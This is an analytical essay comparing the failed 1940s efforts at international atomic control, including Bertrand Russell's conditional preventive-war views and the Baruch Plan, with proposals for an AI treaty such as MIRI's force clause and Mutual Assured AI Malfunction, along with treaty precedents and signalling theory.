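Some advocates of force wanted international control as much as Oppenheimer did. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the military analyst George Eliot proposed that Washington give Moscow an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have atomic bombs dropped on its atomic facilities. The political scientist James Burnham had a larger aim. In *The Struggle for the World* (1947), he wanted to destroy the Communist state by political subversion and, if that failed, to bomb Soviet military targets.

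Zaidi and Dafoe find similar views among generals, including Curtis LeMay and Carl Spaatz, and in Joseph and Stewart Alsop's newspaper columns. James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, wrote in 1947 that the years before any other power could attack America with weapons of mass destruction were "our years of opportunity", a phrase that a supporter of the Baruch Plan could also have used.

Eliot's reasoning was also more consistent than the hope for a voluntary agreement. Stalin was very unlikely to accept inspection freely, so anyone determined to have it would have had to force him. Zaidi and Dafoe include a successful American strike, or other coercion, among the few very different circumstances in which international control might have come about.

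### What Bertrand Russell advocated

The philosopher Bertrand Russell is the best-known and most disputed case, because people remember him as a pacifist. He opposed most wars but had supported the one against Hitler. In October 1945 he proposed an American-led confederation that would invite the Soviet Union to join. If Moscow refused after being given time to consider, he thought war would be justified and "a casus belli would not be difficult to find". In December 1947 he told the Royal Empire Society that a powerful alliance should make Russia choose between joining on the alliance's terms and war, and that he was inclined to think Russia would give way.

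Most of the controversy concerns a talk Russell gave at Westminster School in London in November 1948. Nigel Lawson, then a pupil and later Chancellor of the Exchequer, recalled that Russell had called for an American nuclear attack before the Soviet Union acquired the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe quote this recollection, but the published text is more qualified. Russell's main recommendation was to strengthen the Western alliance until Moscow saw that it could not win a war. When asked afterwards about Britain's chances in another war, he said that if Soviet aggression continued, there were three possibilities: a war before the Soviets had the bomb, a far more destructive war after they had it, or submission. He dismissed submission and said the choice between the other two seemed clear.

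Scholars mostly agree about what Russell said but disagree about what to call it. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, argues that Russell proposed a conditional threat meant to prevent war. Blitz contrasts him with the mathematician John von Neumann, who reportedly asked why the Soviets should not be bombed today if they could be bombed tomorrow. Moscow could have avoided Russell's war by accepting international control, but nothing it did would have satisfied von Neumann. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, calls Russell's policy a conditional form of preventive war and stresses that until 1947 Russell generally expected the Soviets to yield. In a later reply to Blitz, Perkins wrote that he did not much mind which label people used.

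In *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, Lackey (1996) argues that the condition excuses very little. Stalin would have given way only if he believed the threat, and he would probably have believed it only if Truman had committed himself publicly and irrevocably. So in practice Russell was recommending either "ineffective bluffs or murderous commitments". Lackey adds that Russell knew very little about how the Soviets would react, and was not entitled to proceed as if he did.

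Russell's own statements make him harder to defend. In May 1948 he wrote privately to Walter Marseille, an American psychiatrist, that he did not expect the Russians to yield without war and thought the war would be worthwhile. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". But when a BBC interviewer asked him in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war, he said it was "entirely true". He explained that he had wanted to press Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan, and that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called".

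Two of Russell's biographers, Ronald Clark and Ray Monk, suspected him of covering up his past, whereas Blitz thinks years of hostile questions had confused him. Not all of Russell's contemporaries accepted the distinction between threatening war and urging it. Bone reports in *Two Letters Preventive War 1950–51* that the Cambridge University Labour Club, of which Russell was president, voted 28 to 8 in November 1950 to condemn his recent statements on preventive war.

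Lawson's version is unfair because it leaves out the condition. But Russell's answer to the BBC shows that he wanted the West to make a threat it was ready to carry out, so his proposal was much closer to Eliot's than to Bohr's.

### Why the United States did not attack

The American public had just come through a world war and wanted its soldiers home. An unprovoked attack would have been unpopular, and some officials thought it contrary to American principles. Many also believed that alliances and economic aid to Europe could contain the Soviet Union, and that Moscow wanted to avoid war.

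Officials were also confident that they had time. They thought the Soviet Union lacked high-grade uranium and the industry to build a bomb quickly. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, described the gap between the two countries' industries in 1948 as an "oxcart-versus-automobile situation". One war plan assumed that the American monopoly would most probably last until 1956. Many policymakers were so sure of the lead that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests. Russell later complained, in a passage quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Distinguished Dissenter*, that Western statesmen had trusted in their technical superiority and seen no danger of the Soviets catching up. This confidence also weakened the case for a treaty, since a government that expects to stay ahead has little reason to give anything up.

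Even a more worried president would have struggled to carry out an attack. American planners knew too little about the Soviet programme to choose targets, and its facilities were widely scattered. The United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and it had trouble assembling and delivering them. The Soviet army still had 175 divisions after demobilising. Zaidi and Dafoe think a limited strike would probably have led to a general war, with Soviet forces occupying much of Europe for at least a year. By their rough estimate, the war would have killed millions of Soviet citizens and at least hundreds of thousands of America's allies.

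Public support for preventive war grew appreciably only after 1950, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb and the original reason for attacking had gone. In April 1950 NSC-68, a major review of American strategy, rejected preventive war. It argued that responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive", and that even victory would bring the United States little closer to winning the contest of ideas.

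### The force clause in the MIRI agreement

The question of force has come up again with AI, including in draft treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty to limit the size of training runs, has an article on "Protective Actions". If there is credible evidence that a state or other group is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the rules, or is about to, any party may act to stop it, including by cyber operation, seizure of chips or military strike on AI facilities. This applies even if the target has not signed the agreement. A country that withdraws must give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and it remains subject to the article afterwards.

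The drafters attach a number of safeguards:

- Force is a last resort. Except in emergencies, states must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.
- The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must limit harm to civilians where practical.
- No state may use the clause to take territory, change a government or pursue wider military aims.
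- The attacker must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and must stop once they are met.
- The agreement's Executive Council reviews each action afterwards and can penalise a state that misused the clause.

In return, the parties promise not to treat an action that meets these requirements as aggression or to retaliate for it.

Treaties usually leave such matters unsaid. The drafters prefer to be explicit because they think deterrence is essential to the agreement, and because a written clause lets them limit force that states might use anyway. MIRI's *Summary* says that the agreement is meant to prevent military conflict. It says that governments that understand the danger may attack a superintelligence project with or without a treaty, and that verification and a procedure for disputes would give them alternatives. The drafters' precedents include the Stuxnet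 cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment, the American and Israeli air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. In each case, much stronger states acted against a weaker one that had no nuclear weapons.

The safeguards have some gaps. The Executive Council would at first consist of the United States and China and would decide by consensus, so it apparently could not rule against either country without that country's consent. Baruch had wanted to stop any great power from shielding itself in this way. The promise not to retaliate also binds only countries that join the treaty.

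The legal basis is also open to dispute. The draft describes these actions as pre-emptive self-defence under the UN Charter. Blitz, writing about Russell, distinguishes a pre-emptive attack, which responds to an imminent assault, from a preventive one, which responds to a more distant danger. An influential legal test formulated by US Secretary of State Daniel Webster in the 1840s allowed pre-emptive force only against a danger that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". By this standard, stopping a training project in its early stages would be preventive. The drafters reply that superintelligence could do so much damage so quickly that nobody would have time to respond later. Russell gave much the same reason for acting before 1949.

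### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A second proposal would rely on threats even without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

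The centre explains the logic in AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*. A state that built superintelligence could undermine its rivals' security if it kept control of it, and everyone's if it lost control. Its rivals would have reason to stop the project in either case, and could threaten to sabotage it, for example by cyberattack. If the threat was convincing, they might never have to carry it out, because no state would begin a bid for dominance that it expected others to stop.

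The action MAIM threatens would come earlier than in its Cold War model. Under mutual assured destruction, each side promises to retaliate if the other attacks first, so a country that does not attack is safe. Under MAIM, a state would strike at a rival's project before it succeeded, even though the rival had attacked nobody. This makes MAIM closer to the preventive proposals of the 1940s, although disabling a data centre is a far smaller act than bombing a country. Unlike those proposals, MAIM is meant to be mutual. Moscow had no comparable way to threaten the American bomb programme in 1946, whereas today the United States and China could each interfere with the other's AI projects.

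*The Jackpot Jinx or Why Superintelligence Strategy Is Wrong* argues that MAIM would not settle into a Nash equilibrium, a stable state in which neither side could do better by changing its own behaviour. It says the threats would make miscalculation more likely because nobody could be sure what would provoke an attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to such critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They expect threats of sabotage in any case and want governments to add measures that make those threats less dangerous.

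### Whether a threat strengthens an offer or spoils it

Supporters of enforcement think a ban would be ineffective without it. The MIRI drafters want deterrence to work even on a government that wrongly believes superintelligence would benefit it, since arguments will have failed to persuade that government. They also point to North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

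Critics worry about how the threat would look to the government receiving it. George Kennan, who devised the policy of containing the Soviet Union, warned in 1947 that tactless threats could leave Moscow unable to back down, even if backing down was the sensible choice. He advised making demands in a way that let the Soviets comply without losing too much prestige. Blitz thinks Russell's case is weaker because Russell never answered this concern. Bohr had made a similar point about coercion in 1945.

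A threat of force endangers an AI treaty more if it comes from a country that is also trying to stay ahead. As Hatz notes, *Superintelligence Strategy* combines MAIM with a plan to make the United States more competitive in AI. Another study in her review concludes from the Baruch Plan that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's advantage. China could see an American offer of restraint backed by a threat of sabotage as an ultimatum to accept second place.

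A government that expects an attack on a visible project may also scatter the work, conceal it, or try to finish before anyone notices. The threat of attack worsens the trade-off between transparency and security that Stalin faced, because a list of the chip facilities monitored under the MIRI draft would also be a list of targets. The draft's limits on force reduce this problem only for governments that trust the others to respect those limits.

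Einstein suggested avoiding the threat altogether by inviting the Soviet Union into a world government and, if it declined, starting without it while still seeking its membership. This is less dangerous, but like Guerreschi's assembly, it leaves the most important holdout free to carry on, which is why Russell rejected it.

I find the critics more convincing about threats between the United States and China, because both have nuclear weapons and attacking either could start a far worse war than the one the attack was meant to prevent. The force clause would be more believable and less dangerous against a smaller country that both opposed. It may also matter most there, since the draft assumes that the two leading powers have already agreed.

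The 1940s can't settle the argument, because Washington never issued the ultimatum. Nobody knows whether Stalin would have given way, as Russell expected in 1947, or fought, as Russell expected in 1948. The period also isn't a clear test of whether threats make a rival speed up its weapons program and hide it. Stalin did both without an ultimatum, but the bombing of Japan and the American nuclear monopoly may already have seemed like threats to him.

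The decade does show that having the only atomic bombs did not give the United States a reliable way to stop a rival from building one. It also shows how badly an intelligent person could misjudge the alternatives to force. In an April 1948 article, Russell listed six possible futures. He thought the best would be a lasting division of the world between the two blocs, which he considered unlikely, and the next best would be an early war that America won. He thought a Soviet return to capitalism was highly improbable. The two blocs coexisted for some forty years, and then Soviet communism collapsed. If the United States had followed Russell's advice and Stalin had refused, it would have fought an atomic war to prevent a future that did not happen. Supporters of force against AI projects would answer that people could live alongside a hostile Soviet Union but might not survive a superintelligence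 that nobody controlled.

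## Researchers who read the nuclear failures as warnings

Campaigners for an AI treaty and supporters of force have both used the history of the 1940s to argue for what they already wanted. A smaller group of researchers has studied the same history to learn what it implies for AI. Several of them think AI will need some form of international governance, but they find little evidence in the nuclear record that rival governments will agree to it early.

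### How Zaidi and Dafoe studied the 1940s

Zaidi and Dafoe started from the hopeful idea that when a technology threatens everyone, the benefits of cooperation are so great that powerful people might set aside their narrower interests. They studied the years from 1943 to 1951 to see whether powerful people had done so. They relied mainly on other historians' work, above all Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon*, and chose this case partly because influential people in the country with the nuclear monopoly had seriously considered giving it up. They thought the next best case was the effort between 1920 and 1945 to put aviation under international control.

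Campaigners could use several of the nine lessons. Radical proposals can become official policy, scientists have real power to shape them, and even officials who care mainly about national power may support control. But much of the support in 1946 was shallow. Baruch and his team wanted only a deal that required no substantial compromise from the United States, and they gave up on international control once the Soviet Union refused their terms. Byrnes's enthusiasm varied with how flexible he thought the Soviets were and how well the American weapons programme was going.

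The American effort was also muddled. Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him, and soon regretted it. Scientists spent much of 1946 fighting over whether civilians or soldiers should run atomic energy at home, which left them less time to examine the plan for international control. Many Americans believed in a single "atomic secret" that would give Moscow the bomb if it leaked, though scientists kept explaining that the basic science was already public. When Molotov arrived in New York that October, his friendly remarks led American officials to expect a mild speech, but he attacked the plan and called Baruch conceited.

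Zaidi and Dafoe do not think these blunders support the missed opportunity argument, because clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have produced an agreement. Any sequence of steps towards control would have favoured one side, Stalin wanted a bomb, and American officials wanted to keep theirs and seldom looked more than a decade ahead. Even a signed agreement might have broken down quickly, since monitoring was difficult and domestic politics in either country could have turned against it.

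### Five very different versions of the 1940s

Zaidi and Dafoe suggest five "distant counterfactuals" in which control might have succeeded:

- The Soviet Union accepted a junior place in the world. One historian speculates that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in the autumn of 1945.
- The two countries had fewer conflicting interests in Europe and Asia.
- They were equally strong in both conventional and nuclear weapons, which would have made a balanced bargain easier to find.
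- Policymakers cared far more about the distant future or the danger of an arms race.
- The United States stopped the Soviet programme by force.

None of these changes is small enough for 1946 to count as a missed opportunity. AI campaigners are trying to bring about something like the fourth by making leaders much more worried about superintelligence. 1946 is a discouraging example because even the destruction of two cities did not worry leaders enough. The third is closer to today's situation than it was to that of 1946. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons and neither has superintelligence, although the American lead in chips makes them less equal than that suggests.

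The list is a judgement about one case. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that a single large shock could have changed the outcome, which is a little hard to reconcile with their view that there were more causes than were needed to produce the failure. Both could be true if the shock was something like Stalin's death, which might have removed several causes at once. Research on the Soviet side is also thin, and they note that new material appears regularly, so Soviet papers could still change these conclusions.

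### An agreement between unequal rivals

According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude in the RAND report *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance* (2025) that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. They expect rivals to react the same way to any AI proposal that locks in one country's lead.

Boudreaux and colleagues contrast this failure with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. By then each superpower could devastate the other, and both wanted to keep the weapon from spreading. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, had thought eight more countries, including Sweden, Australia and Germany, might acquire the bomb by 1973. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes the result as a tacit partnership between Washington and Moscow, with serious talks from 1965. Boudreaux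 and colleagues think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what "AI stability" would mean and see some benefit in mutual restraint.

This is a problem for anyone who wants a preventive treaty, which has to be agreed before rivals have the dangerous technology. If rivals agree only once each can badly hurt the other, both will already have it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also required little of the superpowers. It let them keep their arsenals and mainly restricted other countries. Mutual vulnerability may have been enough to produce that bargain but not to make either side give up its most powerful weapon.

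Advocates can reply that there may be no safe period for negotiation after superintelligence arrives. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, give a reason to take this seriously, though they are not campaigning for a ban. Rivals usually keep their promises because they expect to deal with each other again and could punish cheating later. With sufficiently powerful AI, as with the first nuclear weapons, a single violation might give the violator so much power that nobody could retaliate.

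The political scientist James Fearon contends in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities, will not overturn mutual nuclear vulnerability. If he is right, a country that fell behind in AI could still deter the leader with its nuclear missiles, and the two would have time to bargain. His argument is less reassuring about a superintelligence that nobody controls, because nuclear deterrence works by threatening governments.

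The advocates' reply also doesn't fully resolve the difficulty, because it explains why governments ought to agree early, while Boudreaux and colleagues describe when governments have been willing to. Even when a danger is urgent, a rival may still think the terms are unfair.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think limits on AI might be easiest to agree on before any country pulls far ahead or has abilities it wants to hide. A government that does not know whether it will win a race has some reason to prefer rules that protect the loser. Shared uncertainty could then help countries reach agreement, as shared vulnerability did in the 1960s. The United States lacked this uncertainty in 1946 because it already had the bomb. It would have had more during the superbomb debate of 1949, though it was still far ahead in atomic bombs.

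### Whether major powers have restricted a weapon they could not replace

Emery-Xu and colleagues classify ways of governing AI by who enforces the rules and by whether the rules apply to its development, spread or use. For the military uses that matter most to states, they consider four arrangements potentially viable:

- a club of countries that keeps the technology from spreading and agrees norms for its use
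- verified limits on development
- an international monopoly, like the one in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report
- the dominance of a single state or organisation that gets far enough ahead

The superintelligence treaties that MIRI and others propose belong mainly to the second kind. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear precedent for major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute.

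They test this against three treaties that look like exceptions. The first is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Governments had little use for germ weapons, which could harm their own side and frightened an enemy less than nuclear weapons did. British analysts thought germ weapons would add a "negligible additional deterrent effect". The convention included no means of verifying compliance, and the Soviet Union flagrantly violated it.

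The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit, but the superpowers had largely given up on putting them there. The treaty also restricted deployment rather than development. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences that did not work well, and the United States withdrew once such defences began to look workable.

Four other treaties are harder tests. The paper's appendix of arms control agreements since 1868 includes three of them but omits the fourth, the 1963 test ban.

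| Treaty | What it restricted | What governments could use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | The total tonnage of battleships and the size of new ones | Cruisers and submarines |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Underground tests |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | American and Soviet land-based missiles of medium range | Longer-range missiles, and missiles on submarines and aircraft |
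| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | All chemical weapons | Nuclear and conventional weapons |

The Washington treaty is a fair counterexample to the general finding, and the hardest to explain away. In 1922 navies still measured their strength in battleships, and neither cruisers nor submarines could fully replace them. Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy nevertheless capped their fleets. But all five already had battleships, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936 after Japan decided to leave, so it is a poor model for a ban that has to last for decades.

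The treaties on missiles and chemical weapons are evidence against the same article's broader claim that invasive monitoring of the great powers has no precedent. Its appendix lists inspections under the missile treaty and an "intrusive verification regime" for chemical weapons. Great powers have let inspectors in, which matters for an AI treaty that would depend on inspections. But in both cases the inspectors were checking on weapons that the governments had decided they could do without.

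The narrower finding mostly holds, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Very few technologies have been powerful, military and impossible to replace, so examples of governments restricting one would be rare in any case. A sceptic can also discount a successful treaty by pointing to a substitute for the restricted technology, and one can nearly always be found afterwards.

Advocates might also say that superintelligence is like biological weapons, because it could turn on the country that built it. But the danger to its own side did not stop the Soviet Union from building a large biological weapons programme after promising not to.

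Emery-Xu and colleagues do not rule out verified limits, and they point out that an intelligent technology has no precedent either. But they worry that limits could keep rivals so close together that each is tempted to cheat, and they consider a club of AI powers the most feasible arrangement. The club would leave its members free to develop AI, and they admit it would not be enough if members kept taking risks to get ahead of each other. Advocates of a preventive treaty are concerned about this same danger.

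### What the Manhattan Project suggests about secrecy

A government that doubts a treaty is possible might prefer to stay ahead in secret and use its lead to make AI safe. Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) examines the Manhattan Project with this sort of plan in mind. Soviet spies got into the project despite its exceptional security. As Hatz reports, Ord therefore rejects the idea of leaving AI safety work until just before powerful AI arrives. Even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory, he expects key ideas to leak, so rival teams would stay close behind and the leader would have very little time for safety research.

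American officials also gave away some knowledge. In August 1945 the government published the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of how it had built the bomb. General Groves supported publication, partly to justify the project's cost and partly to mark the boundary of what people could discuss. He thought the report would be of little use to Moscow. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the Soviet secret police had 30,000 copies of a translation printed. Groves had the second edition omit a reference to an unexpected problem in the Hanford reactors, but the Soviets compared the two editions and noticed.

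This history helps the campaigners more than most of the research does, because it weakens one of the main alternatives to a treaty. But it also gives them a problem: if ideas leak this easily, a treaty could not rely on keeping dangerous methods from a government or company that wanted to break it, which is a reason to control chips as well as research.

### Four uses of the comparison with the bomb

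Hatz searched academic databases and the web for studies that draw on nuclear history or policy to make recommendations about AI. Her review of the 43 she selected suggests that people who agree about the history still disagree about whether the analogy is useful partly because they often use it for different purposes.

Some writers treat nuclear governance as a template for AI. They want a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, or controls on chips like those on uranium. This use of the nuclear comparison depends most on the two technologies being similar, and many of the studies reject direct copying. The agency has had trouble enforcing its rules, and software changes faster than nuclear material and is harder to monitor. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a commentary, goes further and warns that the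 nuclear framework inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors.

Other researchers borrow concepts from nuclear strategy, such as deterrence, stability and mutual vulnerability, which are useful even when the details differ. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* observes that no other body of strategic thought quite rivals nuclear deterrence theory on such questions. One study in Hatz's review combines a model of an arms race with a model of companies racing for a patent. It relies on nuclear theory without assuming that AI is like a bomb, and finds that spending on safety can increase danger by encouraging competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner.

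History can also serve as a warning or widen people's sense of what is possible. In 1946 American officials proposed that an international body own the world's uranium, so ambition alone does not make a similar proposal for AI absurd. Hatz thinks the vocabulary, the warnings and the wider sense of possibility all remain useful despite the differences between nuclear technology and AI.

She is probably too generous about the warnings. A warning that a policy worked for nuclear weapons but would fail for AI is based on the differences between the two. Boudreaux and colleagues, however, draw a different kind of lesson from the Baruch Plan. They warn that a policy that failed in 1946 could fail again for the same reason, but the warning applies only if that reason is still present. A treaty between countries with roughly equal AI programmes would avoid much of that problem.

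The missed opportunity argument uses the past to suggest that rivals could agree on a treaty now. This requires more from the nuclear case than a vocabulary or a wider sense of what is possible. The two situations have to be alike in the ways that determine whether governments will sign, and three differences between them matter most.

### Private developers, no Hiroshima and no plateau

The first difference, that private companies rather than governments are building advanced AI, could make a treaty easier to carry out. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that states often break treaties, whereas even countries with little technology of their own can fine a multinational company billions of dollars. A government that has signed a treaty can also order its companies to stop. But Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that governments will stay so detached from AI development once AI becomes more powerful.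 A treaty designed for companies might then have to restrain armies and intelligence agencies, which are much harder to inspect.

The second difference is that AI has not caused a disaster comparable to Hiroshima. But the bombing was only part of why officials listened to radical ideas in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe also mention the experience of a terrible war, the new international institutions that followed it, and the prestige of the atomic scientists. The scientists failed even with all these advantages. AI advocates lack most of them, and a single disaster would not supply them all.

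The third difference is that AI has no obvious point beyond which further advances add little to a country's security. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to reduce their arsenals because they had reached that point with warheads. Without such a point in AI, the leader always has a reason to continue and the follower always has a reason to cheat.

This makes an agreement harder to reach at any time, but it is a particular problem for anyone who hopes to wait and repeat the arms control of the 1970s and 1980s. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest, more hopefully, that if developers learn to make one class of AI systems reliably safe, governments may see little reason to build riskier ones for a modest gain in ability.

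### Other technologies and the choices governments made

The bomb may be the wrong comparison, depending on how AI develops. Vermeer's RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He chose these because influential people already propose borrowing from the way governments or professions handled them.

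| If AI turns out to be | The most suitable model |
|---|---|
| Very dangerous, expensive to acquire and use, and dependent on equipment that others can monitor | Nuclear technology |
| Potentially very dangerous but widely accessible | Genetic engineering |
| Of minimal risk | The internet |

Vermeer advises caution about using encryption as a model. He considers physical things far easier to govern than information, and he stresses the need for lasting agreement on how people should use a technology. The nuclear record looks better by that standard than it does if judged only by the failure to agree on control in 1946. Dozens of countries could have built or acquired nuclear weapons, but only ten have had them, and one of them, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal.

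The case for a treaty to prevent superintelligence depends on AI staying in the first row of the table. If better algorithms let small groups build dangerous systems on ordinary hardware, AI would move to the second row, where the precedent is weaker. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules for research that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists had already paused some of this work, but they always meant the pause to be temporary, as Emery-Xu and colleagues note. The Asilomar rules let the research resume, and did not prevent a scientist from editing the genes of human babies decades later.

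Röhrlich, a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency, distrusts simple analogies whichever side uses them. She disputes a frequent objection to the nuclear comparison, that atomic energy has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses and AI has none. She replies that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons involved a disagreement about where that line was. Governments, lawyers and engineers had to negotiate it, and they could try to do the same for AI.

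She also thinks that governments make rules for a technology partly to claim leadership in it. When President Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953, he wanted to share civilian nuclear technology and stop weapons from spreading. He also wanted to make nuclear development respectable and to shape the new world order. The eventual system used the instruments that states were willing to accept rather than the most foolproof ones.

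If AI negotiations go the same way, the result will probably be looser than the treaties campaigners have drafted. A loose agreement is better than none for many purposes, but the MIRI drafters chose a strict limit on training runs deliberately, and a treaty weakened in negotiation might not prevent the outcome the drafters fear.

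## What Soviet behaviour shows about signs that a rival would make a deal

A government deciding whether to propose an AI treaty has to judge its rival by what the rival says and does in the open, as American officials did in 1946. Historians can now read some of what Stalin and his ministers wrote to each other about the bomb. Comparing those records with what the Americans could see gives some idea of which signs are worth watching for.

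### Why statements and proposals reveal little

A government that wants a deal will usually say so, but a government that only wants to look peaceful or slow its rival down can easily say the same thing. The political scientist Robert Jervis addressed this problem in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). As *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics* explains, he distinguished signals, which a government can send easily, from indices, which would take too much sacrifice to fake or are too much a part of the government's basic character.

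*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways for leaders to make themselves more believable. They can sink costs by doing something expensive in advance, such as mobilising troops. They can also tie their hands by making a public commitment that people at home will punish them for breaking. Stalin faced no free press or contested elections, so a public promise did little to tie his hands.

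In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), Andrew Kydd concludes that two trustworthy states can reassure each other if trustworthy states will take more risks for the sake of cooperation than untrustworthy ones. A government that scraps some of its missiles will be worse off if its rival takes advantage, but it may accept that risk if it values mutual restraint. A government that hopes to exploit its rival has less to gain from restraint and would be giving up weapons it wants to use. The cut therefore has to be big enough to put off an exploiter, yet small enough for a sincere government to survive a betrayal. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for it, though the participants had much less to lose than governments do.

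Entering negotiations is a weaker sign of willingness to make a deal than it looks. Governments sometimes negotiate to gain an advantage over the other side, and a government that expects the talks to fail may still join them for the publicity. John Maurer points out in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) that scholars and commentators often treat arms talks as evidence that states are becoming more cooperative.

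*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) shows that even statements that are easy to make can change a rival's beliefs when the rival can do more than back down or stand firm. A state that feels threatened may build weapons, look for allies or strike first, so a government takes a risk whenever it says something hostile. That risk makes threats more believable, but friendly statements gain less credibility because they don't carry it.

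### An illustration with invented figures

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival is willing to make a deal. Out of 100 such rivals, 20 would be willing and 80 unwilling. The official then sees one of two signs.

| | Cheap sign, such as calling for a ban | Costly sign, such as destroying weapons under inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Willing rivals who show it | 80%, or 16 of 20 | 80%, or 16 of 20 |
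| Unwilling rivals who show it | 60%, or 48 of 80 | 5%, or 4 of 80 |
| Chance the rival is willing, if it shows the sign | 16 of 64, or 25% | 16 of 20, or 80% |
| Chance the rival is willing, if it does not | 4 of 36, or about 11% | 4 of 80, or 5% |

Willing rivals are equally likely to show either sign. The costly sign reveals far more because so few unwilling rivals imitate it.

The official starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the rival is willing to make a deal. The sign that is easy to give is 80/60, or 1.33, times as common among willing rivals as among unwilling ones, and multiplying the starting odds by this gives 1 to 3. The sign that requires a sacrifice is 16 times as common among willing rivals, which raises the same starting odds to 4 to 1.

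Collecting more signs that a rival can easily give helps less when they share a source. Three such signs would raise the chance that the rival would make a deal to about 37% if they were independent. But a single decision to look peaceful can produce a speech, a draft treaty and a friendly interview in the same month, and the second and third then add almost no evidence to the first.

### The Soviet record from 1945 to 1949

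Both kinds of government could have done everything in the table below.

| Soviet act | Why a willing government might do it | Why an unwilling government might do it | What American officials knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed to a UN commission, December 1945 | To begin negotiating | To look cooperative while keeping its veto | The agreement and its conditions |
| Proposed a ban before settling inspection, June 1946 | To make sure the United States disarmed | To disarm the United States and carry on in secret | The proposal, but not the motive |
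| Refused foreign inspectors | To protect military and political secrets | To hide a bomb programme | The refusal, but not the motive |
| Sped up its bomb project, from August 1945 | As insurance in case talks failed | To get the bomb | That a project existed, but not its progress |

Agreeing to the commission was the least demanding of these acts, because the commission could study the problem and make recommendations but had no power over Soviet plants. Byrnes could have taken Moscow's ready acceptance as a sign that it was giving up very little.

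The proposal for a ban was a slightly discouraging sign, because although a willing government might well have opened with it, it suited an unwilling one perfectly. Soviet diplomacy became more active towards the end of 1946. Stalin and Molotov approved an American draft on general arms reductions as a starting point, and on 14 December a committee of the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted a resolution with most of the wording Molotov wanted. The resolution was a diplomatic success for the Soviet Union, but it did not open any Soviet laboratories to inspection.

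The Soviet bomb project is weaker evidence of bad faith than it seems, because a government willing to make a deal might have had one too. If 80% of willing governments and every unwilling one would have started such a programme, learning about it would lower the estimated chance that the Soviets were willing only from 20% to about 17%.

American officials knew more about the project than the public did. Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet cipher clerk who defected in Ottawa in September 1945, had exposed atomic espionage in Canada. American intelligence also knew that the Soviet Union was mining uranium in Czechoslovakia and eastern Germany. But in July 1949, less than two months before the first Soviet test, the CIA still thought the most likely date for it was mid-1953.

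Molotov also publicly warned the UN General Assembly on 29 October 1946 that if one side had atomic bombs, "atomic bombs, and perhaps something else, may be found on the other side". By Trager's reasoning, this warning deserved more attention than Molotov's friendlier remarks, because it risked encouraging the Americans to build more weapons.

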